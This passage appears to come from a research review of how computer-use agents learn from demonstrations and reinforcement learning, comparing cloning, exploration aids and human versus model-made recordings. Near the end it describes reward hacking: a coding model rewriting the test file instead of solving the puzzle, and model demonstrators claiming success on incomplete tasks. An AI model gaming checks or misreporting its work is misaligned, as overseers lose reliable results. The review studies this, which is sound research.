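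The agents first copied demonstrations and then trained by reinforcement learning. According to Humphreys and colleagues, the project collected only 17 hours of demonstrations, and agents trained by cloning alone solved just 5% more tasks than a random policy. Liu and colleagues report that starting from a clone often brought no improvement over reinforcement learning alone.

Liu and colleagues blamed overfitting. A few demonstrations cover only a small share of the pages an agent may meet, and a large network can memorise them without learning anything that applies to other pages. In their experiments, agents that had cloned ten demonstrations before reinforcement learning tended to submit forms too early, probably because every demonstration includes a click on "Submit" while the boxes to tick differ each time, which makes that click the easiest action to learn. Other agents repeatedly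 ticked and unticked the same box.

### Using demonstrations to narrow the search

Liu and colleagues instead used demonstrations to limit which actions the agent tried. From a recording of someone forwarding an email, their software derived a workflow: click an email title, click "Forward", type an address into a text box, click "Send". The workflow does not specify which email to choose or which address to type.

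Any recording fits many workflows. The same click could count as "click something near the word Bob", which is too specific to be useful elsewhere, or as "click any block on the page", which rules out very little. A simple exploration policy learned by trial and error which workflow steps led to rewards, and chose at random among the actions that fitted each step. A separate neural network then trained on the policy's stored successes and on its own attempts, so it never copied the human recordings directly.

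Narrowing the choices at each step can make an agent much more likely to succeed by chance. In the library task, choosing from two actions at each step instead of 20 would raise a random agent's chance of success from one in 64 million to one in 64.

The table compares the two uses of demonstrations, with the same network and ten demonstrations per task.

| Task | Steps needed, at most | Cloning, then reinforcement learning | Workflow-guided exploration |
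|---|---|---|---|
| Tick 5 to 12 named boxes | 13 | 0% | 84% |
| Fill in a form whose fields change order | 4 | 5% | 100% |
| Handle an email in an inbox | 4 | 43% | 99% |
| Act on one social-media post | 2 | 15% | 100% |
| Act on every matching post | 12 | 1% | 0% |

Workflows raised the success rate by an average of 42 percentage points across all the harder tasks in this comparison. On several of the hardest, ten demonstrations used for workflows worked better than 1,000 used for cloning. In the simpler version of the airline task, the agent earned an average reward of 0.97 with one demonstration, compared with 0.57 for the World of Bits agent with about 80.

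These results count against cloning from a handful of recordings, but they don't show that an agent can learn without people. The workflows still came from human demonstrations, and someone had to design a language for describing them in terms of page elements. The method also fails if random choices within a workflow never lead to a reward, because the agent then has no successes to learn from. It scored 0 on the full flight-booking task for this reason (last row of the table).

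### Making the task easier instead

Gur and colleagues used no human recordings and started the agent on easier versions of each task. In one method, a script that knew the correct answers filled in each field with a set probability, for example 0.85, before the agent took over. On a form with three fields, the script would complete all of them in 61% of runs and leave one in another 33%, so the agent often succeeded early in training. The probability then fell gradually to zero, until the agent was filling in the whole form.

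They also rewarded partial progress. Let $\Phi(s)$ be the share of the relevant page elements that already match the goal. An action that changes the page from $s$ to $s'$ earns an extra reward of:

$$\gamma\left(\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\right)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount for later rewards. In the flight form, three elements count, so entering the correct date raises $\Phi$ by $1/3$ and earns a reward immediately. Clicking the date field without choosing a date earns nothing.

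Another method gave the agent an endless supply of practice tasks with known answers by starting from the answers. A simple program filled in a form at random, and a second network, the instructor, wrote an instruction that the finished form would satisfy. For example, a form that read "Boston to Denver, 3 March" became a request for that flight. The instructor got 96% of its instructions fully right.

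No single improvement produced any successes on the flight form. The agent also needed extra inputs showing which words in the instruction matched words on the page. With these inputs, the easier starting points brought success above 90%, the instructor's tasks brought it to 99%, and rewards for partial progress brought it to 100%.

The experiment replaced human recordings with other knowledge of the correct answer. A script that can fill in any field correctly is effectively a demonstrator, and rewarding partial progress requires knowing what the finished page should look like. Few real tasks provide such a script or a known finished page. The experiment also covered only the first page of the flight task and left out choosing a flight.

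Learning without demonstrations was slower, but the final results were not always worse. On several easy tasks, Liu and colleagues' agent, which learned with demonstrations, needed fewer than 1,000 training steps on average, while Gur and colleagues' agent, which learned without them, needed more than 3,000. On a harder task involving a pie-shaped menu, the agent with demonstrations reached 52% success after 13,000 steps. The agent without them took 31,000 steps to match that rate, but eventually reached 100%.

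### Copying and feedback at the same time

Humphreys and colleagues at DeepMind returned to the plain combination of cloning and reinforcement learning that World of Bits had tried, because they suspected it had lacked data. They paid 77 people to record more than 2.4 million demonstrations of the 104 MiniWoB++ tasks, around 400 times as much data as earlier studies had used. The recording took about 6,300 hours, or roughly nine seconds per demonstration. Before training, they removed the failed attempts, about 5% of the demonstrations, and many of the moments when the person was idle.

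The agent, CC-Net, learned everything from scratch instead of starting from a language model. Its vocabulary had 370 words and some spare slots for others. It received an image of the page and a list of its elements, and controlled a mouse and keyboard as a person would.

CC-Net copied people and learned from rewards at the same time, by minimising a sum of two losses:

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{BC}}, \qquad \lambda = 1$$

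Here $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the reinforcement-learning loss, $L_{\text{BC}}$ is the cloning loss and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the cloning loss. Copying makes the agent succeed often enough early on for reinforcement learning to work, and the rewards correct faults in the copying. Because the cloning term stays throughout training, it also keeps the agent near human behaviour, much as the KL penalty does in WebGPT. Humphreys and colleagues saw early signs that cloning first might make learning more efficient, but did not publish those results.

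The combination matched the average human score across the whole set of tasks. Either method alone did much worse. In the table, a score of 1.00 means success every time. The last column gives results for DOM-Q-Net, an earlier agent that used reinforcement learning without demonstrations.

| Task | CC-Net, cloning alone | CC-Net, both | People | DOM-Q-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| click-dialog: close a dialog box | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
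| choose-date: pick a date in a calendar | 0.12 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| login-user: enter a name and password | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| book-flight: find and book a flight | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.87 | not given |

An agent trained only by cloning could close a dialog box, which takes one click, but it never logged in. Logging in takes several exact actions in a row, so compounding errors are a likely cause, though nobody tested this. DOM-Q-Net is the best evidence from this period that an agent can learn from feedback alone. It solved three of the four tasks without copying anyone, but it selected page elements directly instead of steering a cursor, so it had far fewer actions to search through. An agent restricted to page elements cannot draw, drag or click on a point inside an image, and many MiniWoB++ tasks require one of these.

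The agent's performance kept rising with more data, up to the full 6,300 hours. With a thousandth of the recordings, about six hours' worth, it quickly memorised them and did no better than with reinforcement learning alone. The 17 hours in World of Bits were near the bottom of this range, which may explain why copying had seemed so useless. The experiment is slightly unfair to small datasets, though, because Humphreys and colleagues reduced $\lambda$ along with the amount of data, to about 0.03 for the smallest set, so training also gave less weight to copying. They suggest that a small dataset might help more if the agent cloned it first, stopped before memorising it and then trained with a KL penalty.

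Copying people can teach an agent a sequence of actions that it would be very unlikely to find by acting at random. MiniWoB agents normally receive a list of the text they need to enter. In a side experiment, Humphreys and colleagues took this list away, and CC-Net still filled in forms. It had learned from the recordings of people to highlight the words in the instruction and drag them into the right box.

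All these results come from a single training run per condition. Scores for individual tasks vary a lot from run to run, so small differences in the table mean little, but gaps such as 0.00 against 1.00 are too large to dismiss, especially as they recur across dozens of tasks. Even with more data, CC-Net never succeeded at finding and deleting a file with typed commands, although people could do it after some training.

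### Removing the cloning stage from a language-model agent

CC-Net started with no knowledge, so its need for demonstrations is weak evidence about agents built on language models. *WEBAGENT-R1* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) provides a more relevant test. Its agents read the code of web pages and worked on WebArena-Lite, which uses self-hosted sites including a forum, a shop and a map. The agents trained on 647 tasks and were tested on another 165.

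In the standard version, the agent first cloned 9,460 public expert trajectories. It then trained with M-GRPO, a version of GRPO for tasks with many steps. For each task, the agent makes a group of $G$ attempts in separate browsers that open on the same page. A script gives each attempt a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0, and the advantage of attempt $i$ is:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

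Every action in an attempt shares that attempt's advantage. If two attempts out of eight succeed, each success gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. As in PRO-CUA, the agent learns nothing from a group with identical rewards. A limit on the size of each update and a KL penalty keep the policy from changing too fast. Because web pages are long, software replaces earlier pages in the agent's history with short placeholders but keeps the full list of actions.

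To test the value of cloning, Wei and colleagues trained one agent without it. They trained another on demonstrations to which a strong reasoning model had added long written reasoning.

| Starting model | Preparation | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 6.1% | Slightly lower |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Cloning | 20.0% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Cloning with long reasoning | 24.5% | 30.3% |
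| Llama 3.1-8B | Cloning | 20.6% | 44.8% |

The agent without cloning did not improve. It often produced incomplete commands, such as a click with no target, so it rarely earned a reward. The scarcity of successes explains part of its failure to improve. If the agent had a 6.1% chance of success on every task, about 60% of groups of eight attempts would contain no success, compared with 17% for the cloned agent. But the agent would still have learned something from the other 40%, so scarcity may not be the whole explanation. The chance of success probably varied widely between tasks, with the successes concentrated on a few easy ones.

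Cloning and reinforcement learning each added about 14 points to the 3-billion-parameter agent's score. The finished agent built on the larger Llama model beat OpenAI's o3, which scored 39.4% without any training on these tasks. The same Llama model reached only 23.0% with filtered cloning and 30.3% with DigiRL's method.

Long reasoning gave the agent a better start, but the agent then gained only 5.8 points from feedback, against 13.9 for the other agent. Wei and colleagues suspect that it had learned fixed patterns of reasoning and so explored less. The two agents' final results differed by only six tasks, which could be chance.

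The experiment is good evidence that a small model may need some preparation, but weaker evidence that the preparation must be human demonstrations. The most obvious fault was malformed commands, which a modest number of examples from any source might have fixed. In *VLM Q-Learning*, Grigsby, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report that openly available models that read images also struggle with strict command formats, and that developers normally correct this by fine-tuning on expert demonstrations. Grigsby and colleagues instead used a form of reinforcement learning that can also learn from poor decisions, whether the agent's own or a larger model's. EvoCUA's short first stage served a similar purpose.

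### Agents trained directly from a general model

Later experiments with more capable starting models gave the opposite result. *WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model that reads images, by reinforcement learning without adding a cloning stage. The model's success rate rose from 26.2% to 42.9% on 1,167 test tasks, all on websites not used in training. The PRO-CUA experiments also improved general-purpose Qwen3-VL models without first training them on human recordings.

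Bai and colleagues used a very simple update, filtered cloning repeated on fresh attempts. Their only refinement was to leave out steps that had not changed the screen, even in successful runs, because the untrained model often repeated useless clicks. They applied this method to nearly 300,000 tasks on about 128,000 websites.

Many of those tasks were easier parts of harder ones. GPT-4o wrote a checklist for each original task and built new tasks from parts of the list. One original task was to find an upcoming concert by a winner of the Chopin piano competition, with details of both the pianist and the event. A reduced version required only the details of the pianist. These reduced tasks resemble Gur and colleagues' easier starting points, but no script had to contain the answers in advance, because a model judged each attempt against the checklist.

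Phone agents have improved in the same way. In *MobileGUI-RL*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL models on simulated Android phones. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, rose from 22.0% to 30.0%, and the 32-billion-parameter model reached 44.8%. To create training tasks, the researchers let an agent explore apps and used GPT-4o to infer an instruction that would explain each sequence of actions, much as the instructor network had done for flight forms. Their reward penalised giving up early, a failure similar to clicking "Submit" at once.

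These projects mostly avoid the exploration problem by choosing tasks where it does not arise. MobileGUI-RL used a language model to simulate each task in text, then trained only on tasks that the untrained agent completed in the simulation. *WM-R1* (2026) describes a similar filter, which removes tasks that the starting model completes less than 5% or more than 80% of the time. An agent trained this way becomes more reliable at tasks it can already sometimes complete. For a task it has never completed, it still needs an easier version, a better starting model or a demonstration.

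Demonstrations can also produce larger gains. In *MobileRL* (2025), Qwen2.5-VL-7B's success rate on AndroidWorld tasks rose from 27.6% to 50.2% after cloning recorded actions, then to 56.8% after further cloning with written reasoning, all before reinforcement learning began. The recordings came from human annotators and the AndroidControl dataset and supplied about 121,500 training steps. Copying therefore added 29 points, while MobileGUI-RL gained 8 points from feedback on the same model. The comparison is rough because the two projects used different data and prompts, as their different starting scores suggest. Both results are far below the current best, which *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) reports as 100% on AndroidWorld, from a system that divides each task among several agents.

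Even an agent that starts with a fair number of successes may not improve steadily. The agent in *Mobile-Agent-v3* (2025) completed 27.1% of OSWorld-Verified tasks before online reinforcement learning. Training raised this to 34.9% when stored successful runs were mixed back into the training data. Without them, the agent struggled to learn from so many failed runs.

### What the general model had already learned

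The strongest objection to these results is that the "general" model, Qwen3-VL, had already been trained on computer-use tasks. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes training on large amounts of data from desktop, phone and web interfaces, including complete multi-step tasks with written reasoning. An automated system produced most of these trajectories, people checked some of them, and human annotators helped to label what was on the screen. Bai and colleagues themselves attribute the model's good starting performance to this training, which had even used the same prompt format.

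So the WebGym agent did learn from demonstrations, but other people had arranged that training. The same is more clearly true of *ZeroGUI* (2025), which promises online learning "at zero human cost". It starts from UI-TARS and Aguvis, two models already trained heavily on interface data, and UI-TARS had learned from corrections written by human annotators. The "zero human cost" therefore applies only to the last stage of training.

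This objection leaves a narrower case for skipping the copying stage, which is that a developer who starts from a model like Qwen3-VL may not need to record anyone. The demonstrations used to train such a model also seem to be largely machine-made, so the human share of what the agent copies may already be small. These projects cannot show that a model with no examples of computer use in its training could get as far through feedback alone.

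The WebGym and WebAgent-R1 teams both skipped cloning, but the WebGym agent improved by 17 points while the WebAgent-R1 agent got slightly worse. Prior exposure to interface data may explain the difference, but the comparison does not settle the matter because the WebGym model was also larger, worked from screenshots and practised on about 450 times as many tasks. A clean test would pre-train the same model with and without recordings of computer use, then give both versions the same reinforcement learning. None of these projects ran that test, which would mean paying for pre-training twice.

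Developers who could leave out the copying stage have mostly kept it, even though it uses computing power that could go to reinforcement learning. The *Step-GUI Technical Report* (2025) describes an agent that also starts from Qwen3-VL but goes through two more stages of preparation before reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (July 2026) describes an agent trained with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In *DynaWeb* (2026), the agent practises on web pages generated by another model, with expert trajectories from real websites mixed in at random, similar to CC-Net's training. These choices suggest that demonstrations still help, but are weak evidence that agents need them, because a developer who already has good recordings has little reason to leave them out.

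## Which demonstrations best prepare an agent for the feedback stage?

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen actions that the agent sometimes tries. A clone that completes many tasks but always does them the same way can therefore be a worse starting point than a slightly weaker one that varies its approach. In WebAgent-R1, the clone that scored higher before reinforcement learning scored lower after it, which hints at this effect.

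Demonstrations best prepare an agent for the feedback stage when the policy trained on them has good coverage. This means the policy gives a reasonable probability to every action that could lead to success, including actions that are rare in the demonstrations.

### How a clone loses a rare action

Suppose the library's list of loans allows five actions. Clicking "Renew" works for most accounts. For the rest, it does nothing and shows no error, and only the "Extend loan" link in a side menu works. The page looks the same for both kinds of account. Some experienced users know to use the link, so 10% of demonstrators click it.

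With ten recordings of this page, there is a 35% chance that none of them shows the link. If none does, a clone that matches the recordings exactly gives "Renew" a probability of 1 and the link a probability of 0. It scores well because "Renew" works on most accounts, but on the others every attempt fails, and reinforcement learning cannot help. A neural network would give the link a tiny probability instead of 0, but this makes no practical difference if the agent tries the link only once in a million attempts.

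Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, measure coverage against the demonstrator's own habits. A policy $\pi$ has coverage $\gamma$ if, for every situation $s$ and action $a$:

$$\pi(a\mid s)\;\ge\;\gamma\,\pi_{\text{demo}}(a\mid s)$$

If coverage is $\gamma=0.1$ and demonstrators take an action 10% of the time, the agent takes it at least 1% of the time, so the agent may need ten times as many attempts as a demonstrator to try that action once. An exact clone can have a coverage of 0. Wagenmaker and colleagues constructed tasks on which, at least half the time, a clone trained on too few demonstrations never takes an action it needs. In those cases, the clone cannot learn a near-optimal policy, however many more attempts it makes.

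Repeated attempts give a rough idea of coverage in real agents. OpenCUA-Qwen2-7B solved about twice as many tasks in 16 attempts as in one. *MolmoWeb* (Gupta, Wolters and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for a web agent trained only by imitation. On Online-Mind2Web, its 8-billion-parameter model completed 35.3% of tasks in one attempt and 60.5% at least once in four attempts. Some of the extra successes may be false, because four attempts give the automatic judge four chances to approve a failure.

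### Adding variety where recordings are scarce

Posterior Behavioral Cloning, or PostBC, makes the policy more varied in situations with few recordings. It treats the demonstrators' true habits as unknown and averages over all the habits that could have produced the recordings, starting from the assumption that every habit is equally likely. If $c(s)$ recorded steps come from situation $s$, $c(s,a)$ of them show action $a$, and there are $m$ possible actions, the average is:

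$$\pi_{\text{post}}(a\mid s)=\frac{c(s,a)+1}{c(s)+m}$$

The one imaginary recording added for each action makes a large difference when there are ten real recordings and almost none when there are a thousand. In the table, all ten recordings show "Renew", while 100 of the thousand show the link.

| Action | Clone, 10 recordings | Posterior, 10 recordings | Clone, 1,000 recordings | Posterior, 1,000 recordings |
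|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Renew" | 100% | 73.3% | 90% | 89.7% |
| "Extend loan" | 0% | 6.7% | 10% | 10.0% |
| Each of the other three | 0% | 6.7% | 0% | 0.1% |

After ten recordings, an agent that followed the posterior alone would click something other than "Renew" 27% of the time, and most of those clicks would be useless. The theoretical version of PostBC therefore mixes the posterior with the clone. It gives the posterior a weight of 1 divided by the largest of three numbers: the number of actions, the horizon $T$, and the logarithm of the product of $T$ and the number of demonstrations. In a six-step task with five actions and ten demonstrations, the weight is 1/6. The agent then has a 1.1% chance of clicking the link on each visit to the page, and a 67% chance of clicking it at least once in 100 visits.

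Wagenmaker and colleagues proved that this mixture starts out essentially as well as the clone, with the same worst-case limit on its loss that Rajaraman and colleagues proved for cloning. Its coverage of rare actions is about $1/(m+T)$, ignoring constants and logarithms. No method that starts as well as plain cloning can guarantee much more than $1/m$, so there is little room for improvement unless the task length $T$ is large compared with the number of actions $m$.

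Adding the same amount of randomness everywhere works less well in theory. It also makes the agent's actions more random in situations where the recordings already show clearly what to do, so the amount has to be very small to avoid lowering the starting score. PostBC adds most of its randomness where the recordings give little guidance, so the starting score drops little.

These guarantees apply to problems with few situations and actions. A 1920-by-1080-pixel screen has about two million places to click, so adding one imaginary recording for each would give nearly all the probability to useless clicks. A version for computer use would have to spread probability only over plausible actions, such as clicks on labelled buttons.

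### What PostBC achieved with robots

A robot's actions are continuous, so software cannot simply count them. Wagenmaker and colleagues instead trained a group of models, each on a different random resampling of the demonstrations. The models agree where recordings are plentiful and consistent, and disagree where they are scarce. The final policy learns from the demonstrated actions with some noise added:

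$$\tilde a=a+\alpha w,\qquad w\sim\mathcal N(0,\Sigma(s))$$

Here $\Sigma(s)$ measures how much the models' outputs differ in situation $s$, and $\alpha$ sets the noise strength. Training is still ordinary imitation, and reinforcement learning comes afterwards.

The experiments used human demonstrations of robot tasks in two simulators, Robomimic and Libero. In one kind of feedback stage, the robot made 2,000 attempts, and a separate model learned from the results to estimate the value of each action. The robot then drew several actions from its policy at every step and carried out the one with the highest estimated value. The table compares plain cloning, PostBC and a version with equal noise in every situation.

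| Task | Clone at start | PostBC at start | Clone after feedback | Equal noise after feedback | PostBC after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robomimic Lift | 71.0% | 69.7% | 68.1% | 76.1% | 81.3% |
| Robomimic Can | 43.1% | 44.7% | 76.9% | 82.4% | 84.5% |
| Robomimic Square | 17.9% | 18.1% | 54.4% | 54.2% | 56.8% |
| Libero, 16 tasks | 22.2% | 23.5% | 36.3% | 47.6% | 63.4% |

On Lift, the clone started slightly ahead of PostBC and finished 13 points behind. The difference was largest on Libero, where one policy had to learn all 16 tasks. On Can and Square, PostBC's lead over equal noise was small enough to be due to chance.

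PostBC also helped with two reinforcement-learning methods. In several Robomimic comparisons, it needed about half as many attempts as plain cloning to reach 75% success. On a real robot arm with ten demonstrations, feedback raised plain cloning's success at putting a toy corn cob in a pot from 3 to 5 out of 20, and PostBC's from 7 to 13. Those samples are small, but the simulated results also favour PostBC.

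The wider range of actions PostBC proposes seems to matter more than the data it collects. On Lift, Wagenmaker and colleagues separately varied which policy made the 2,000 attempts and which proposed actions afterwards. When PostBC proposed the actions, success was above 81% whichever policy had made the attempts. When the clone proposed them, success was 68% with the clone's own attempts and 29% with PostBC's. This test covers only the method that chooses among proposed actions, so exploration could matter more in ordinary reinforcement learning.

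All of these experiments involved robots, and Wagenmaker and colleagues leave open whether the findings extend to language models. They cite several studies in which a language model's fit to its training text did not predict how well it would do after further training. In some, models with a closer fit did worse because they had become overconfident.

### When to stop copying

A developer can also preserve variety by ending the cloning stage early. In *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent*, Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025) studied how to divide computing power between cloning and reinforcement learning. They trained Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) on demonstrations of web tasks by Llama 3.3 (70 billion), saved copies at regular intervals, and started reinforcement learning from several of them. They counted the computing power used for the larger model's failed attempts as well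 as its successful ones.

Switching from cloning to reinforcement learning early, but not immediately, worked best. On new MiniWoB++ tasks, cloning alone reached its highest score after about 11 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations). Cloning followed by reinforcement learning reached the same score after about 6. The table gives the best results for each kind of training. "Familiar" tasks are training tasks with new details, such as a different date.

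| Training | MiniWoB++, familiar | MiniWoB++, new | WorkArena, familiar | WorkArena, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5% | 36.4% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 43.5% | 43.5% | 8.0% | 11.5% |
| Cloning only | 55.2% | 56.7% | 28.4% | 26.4% |
| Cloning, then reinforcement learning | 67.2% | 63.3% | 35.4% | 28.8% |
| Teacher | 63.2% | 61.9% | 36.0% | 44.0% |

WorkArena, a set of office tasks such as ordering equipment and filtering lists, is much harder. Reinforcement learning alone achieved little there because the student rarely succeeded. Cloning for four passes through the demonstrations and then switching to reinforcement learning gave the best student, but it beat cloning alone on new tasks by only 2.4 points, within the margin of error. On 14 of the 33 tasks, no student ever succeeded. Vattikonda and colleagues attribute these failures to gaps in the teacher's ability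 and a lack of rewards to learn from.

Coverage may explain why an early switch helped. The randomness of the student's choices fell sharply at the start of cloning and then more slowly, so a longer cloning stage left less variety for feedback to reinforce. Vattikonda and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but they suggest that the loss of randomness may be why the best reinforcement learning settings changed with the length of the cloning stage. For example, concentrating on tasks of medium difficulty helped a student that had skipped cloning but harmed one that had gone through it.

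The study covered 1,370 combinations of settings, far more than most, but it is a weaker guide to training on human recordings because its demonstrations came from a model and took computing power to produce. With human demonstrations, the main cost would be labour, so the cheapest split between demonstrations and feedback training would depend on wages as well as the price of computing.

### Demonstrations from people and from models

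Most recent computer-use datasets get at least some of their demonstrations from stronger models. Gupta and colleagues made the most direct comparison between these and human demonstrations. They collected 2,700 demonstrations from people and 2,700 from an agent using Google's Gemini 3 Flash, with the same task instructions, and trained the same model on each set.

| Demonstrator | WebVoyager | DeepShop | Online-Mind2Web |
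|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35.4% | 19.8% | 9.0% |
| Gemini agent | 53.0% | 24.4% | 16.8% |

Gupta and colleagues suggest two reasons. People explored more on unfamiliar websites, so their recordings contained more detours. The Gemini agent also read each page's list of labelled elements, which helped it take direct routes. The agent also scrolled by exactly one screen each time, while people scrolled by varying amounts.

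The WebVoyager result probably exaggerates the difference. Gupta and colleagues used the WebVoyager judge to select the Gemini agent's successful runs, and the same kind of judge then scored the trained agents. Training may therefore have favoured behaviour that the judge wrongly approves. Training on the Gemini agent's demonstrations also produced higher scores on the other two tests, but by smaller margins of 5 and 8 points.

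A second comparison produced a more dramatic result, but it is harder to interpret. In *ProCUA-SFT Technical Report*, Jung, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter UI-TARS model on AgentNet, the human recordings from OpenCUA. Its success rate on OSWorld fell from 26.3% to between 8% and 10%. Training it instead on 93,000 runs by Kimi K2.5 raised the rate to 45.0%. The Kimi dataset was much larger, but size does not explain the whole difference, because a model trained on a varied sample of the Kimi runs reached 30.9% after about as much training as the AgentNet model.

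Jung and colleagues blame mistakes in the recordings and a shortage of complex tasks across several applications. Another likely reason is that the Kimi runs matched the test more closely, since many started from OSWorld's own desktop set-ups, while most AgentNet recordings come from Windows and macOS. Human recordings do not always make an agent worse, as AgentNet had improved others, including OpenCUA's and EvoCUA-8B. An agent that has already learned one way of working may do worse at first when trained to copy another.

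#### Cost and variety

Model-made demonstrations are cheaper than human ones, though not vastly so. In *CUA-Universe*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid about 26 cents for each attempt by Kimi K2.5 and accepted 51% of them, so each usable run cost about 51 cents. A human recording in OpenCUA cost about $1.50, including the reasoning that Claude added. The Kimi figure excludes the cost of preparing the software and tasks, which a developer can reuse for many attempts.

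Models can also demonstrate methods that people seldom use on a desktop. Runs in CUA-Universe mix clicks with typed commands, so an agent might find an object on the screen and then edit a hundred similar ones with a single command. A 9-billion-parameter student model trained on 4,923 such runs completed 40.2% of a set of OSWorld tasks when it could use commands, compared with 24.6% before training. Without commands, its score rose only from 21.7% to 23.4%, so it had learned little about operating the screen.

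A model can demonstrate only what it can already do. Jung and colleagues used Kimi both to generate the tasks and to carry them out, so that the tasks would be within its ability. This wastes fewer attempts but leaves out the tasks for which an agent most needs a demonstration. People can also demonstrate private procedures that a general model could not have learned, such as how one company files its expense claims.

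#### Errors and the ceiling

Both kinds of demonstrator make mistakes. A person may click the wrong tab and go back, while a model may report success after missing part of the task. Shi and colleagues kept runs that a judge scored at least 0.75 out of 1, so some accepted runs may be incomplete. Jung and colleagues relied on Kimi's own report of whether it had succeeded.

A student can score higher than its demonstrator's average, because developers can discard the failed demonstrations. On the CUA-Universe test, the student scored 0.582 and its teacher, Kimi, scored 0.522, though the same judging model had selected the training runs and scored the test, which may have favoured the student. On the OSWorld tasks, Kimi scored 54.5% and the student 40.2%. MolmoWeb's 8-billion-parameter agent also scored below its Gemini teacher on all four tests, by 7 to 14 points.

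Training on selected model runs can help an agent outscore humans on a benchmark. According to *OS-Wizard* (2026), training on 10,919 collected runs raised Qwen3.5-27B from 5.9% to 64.1% on ScienceBoard, a test of using scientific software. The reported human score is 59.8%.

All these comparisons measured the agents after imitation alone, so they do not show which demonstrations make feedback work best. The detours that lower the score of a clone trained on human demonstrations might also give it better coverage, because they include more ways of reaching a goal, or they might just as easily be noise. To find out, researchers would need to run reinforcement learning from both clones, with the same tasks and the same number of attempts.

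### What companies disclose

Leading laboratories publish too little to show how much they rely on human recordings. Gupta and colleagues note that the most capable web agents are usually hosted services whose developers reveal little about training data or methods. The release page for GPT-6 Astra, for example, contains little information about either, and Meta has been no clearer about what it did with the recordings of its staff.

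Developers of open models disclose more. NVIDIA reports that it used part of the ProCUA dataset to train Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, one of its general models. Tencent's *UI-Mate* (2026) lists AgentNet among the sources of its task instructions and describes separate stages of imitation and reinforcement learning. These reports show where some of the data came from, but not what the closed laboratories buy or record.

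### Demonstrations as instructions

An agent can also use a demonstration while it works, without changing its parameters. *Work2Skill* (2026) turns recordings of people into written guides called skills. Its dataset contains 350 successful recordings totalling about 8.5 hours, which cover 64 everyday and office tasks from the MyPCBench test and 286 tasks from OSWorld-Verified.

For each recording, a language model reads the list of actions and looks up screenshots or parts of the video when something is unclear. It then writes a skill that explains the rules of the procedure, which steps depend on others, and how to check the result. It replaces details such as names and dates with general descriptions. Software adds the skill to the instructions of the agent doing the task. That agent never receives the recording.

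Skills raised the average score of all four models tested, by 4.7 to 10.5 points on MyPCBench and 3.1 to 7.5 on OSWorld-Verified. GPT-5.5 fully completed 48.4% of the MyPCBench tasks with skills and 23.4% without. In one task, the agent had to book a restaurant table for ten, look up three alternatives and save two of them as favourites. With guides that two earlier methods produced from the same recording, it finished the booking but neglected the alternatives. With the new skill, which included an instruction to deal with the alternatives before confirming the booking, it met every requirement.

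These agents were repeating tasks that someone had already demonstrated, so part of the gain came from being told how to do that exact task. But the skills also added 3.9 to 8.6 points on 64 altered versions of the tasks, for example with a different flight destination and date. The skills could not make up for a weak agent, since the small model Qwen3.5-9B still fully completed only 14% of the MyPCBench tasks with skills written by GPT-5.5.

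UI-Mate follows demonstrations more closely. Software divides a recording into subtasks, each with a goal, a sign that it is complete and a description of the actions. The agent sees the whole list of goals but detailed steps only for the current subtask. The descriptions contain no screen coordinates. The agent's training included demonstrations that did not match the screen, to teach it when to depart from them. On 33 long office tasks, one demonstration raised the full completion rate from 17.2% to 35.4%.

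Those 33 demonstrations were successful runs of the same tasks by a strong agent, not recordings of people. For another 45 tasks, Tencent collected recordings of people doing related but different ones. These would better test whether an agent can adapt what a person shows it, but the published gains do not come from that set.

Demonstrations can come from existing recordings of people using software. *Watch and Learn* (2025) converts online videos into demonstrations, using a model that infers each action from the screens before and after it. Giving these demonstrations to existing agents as examples added up to 3 points on OSWorld. Some ordinary products, including OpenAI's Record & Replay and Claude's "Record a skill" feature, now let people record tasks for personal use.

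Written guidance can also improve the feedback stage. Yoon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals*, use manuals instead of demonstrations. A language model turns sections of a manual into practice tasks with step-by-step plans. The agent follows these plans during reinforcement learning, so it succeeds more often and has more to learn from. If the library's help page mentioned the "Extend loan" link, a plan could lead the agent to click it even though no recording had shown it.

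## What faults and limits does the finished agent inherit from the people it copied?

A cloned policy reproduces its demonstrators' habits, and the feedback stage reliably changes only those that affect the reward. Suppose the instruction is to renew a library book due on Friday, but one demonstrator in five renews every loan on the account. A reward script that checks only that book's due date does not penalise the habit, even if the library allows only a few renewals per book and the user was saving them.

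Copying people also restrains the agent. Actions that no demonstrator would take start out very unlikely, which makes it harder for reinforcement learning to find and exploit a fault in the reward. Developers have used the KL penalty, which discourages the agent from moving away from the clone, partly to preserve this protection. Researchers disagree about how much protection it gives.

### Faults that survive the feedback stage

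Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, traced a rare fault from the demonstrations to the finished model. Their demonstrator was OpenAI's o4-mini and the task was programming, so the evidence about people using computers is indirect. Each task has two files, one containing a puzzle (combine several numbers to reach a target) and the other containing the test that checks the answer. The model can edit both, so it can pass by solving the puzzle or by rewriting the test. A separate calculation, which does not affect the reward, shows whether the answer is right.

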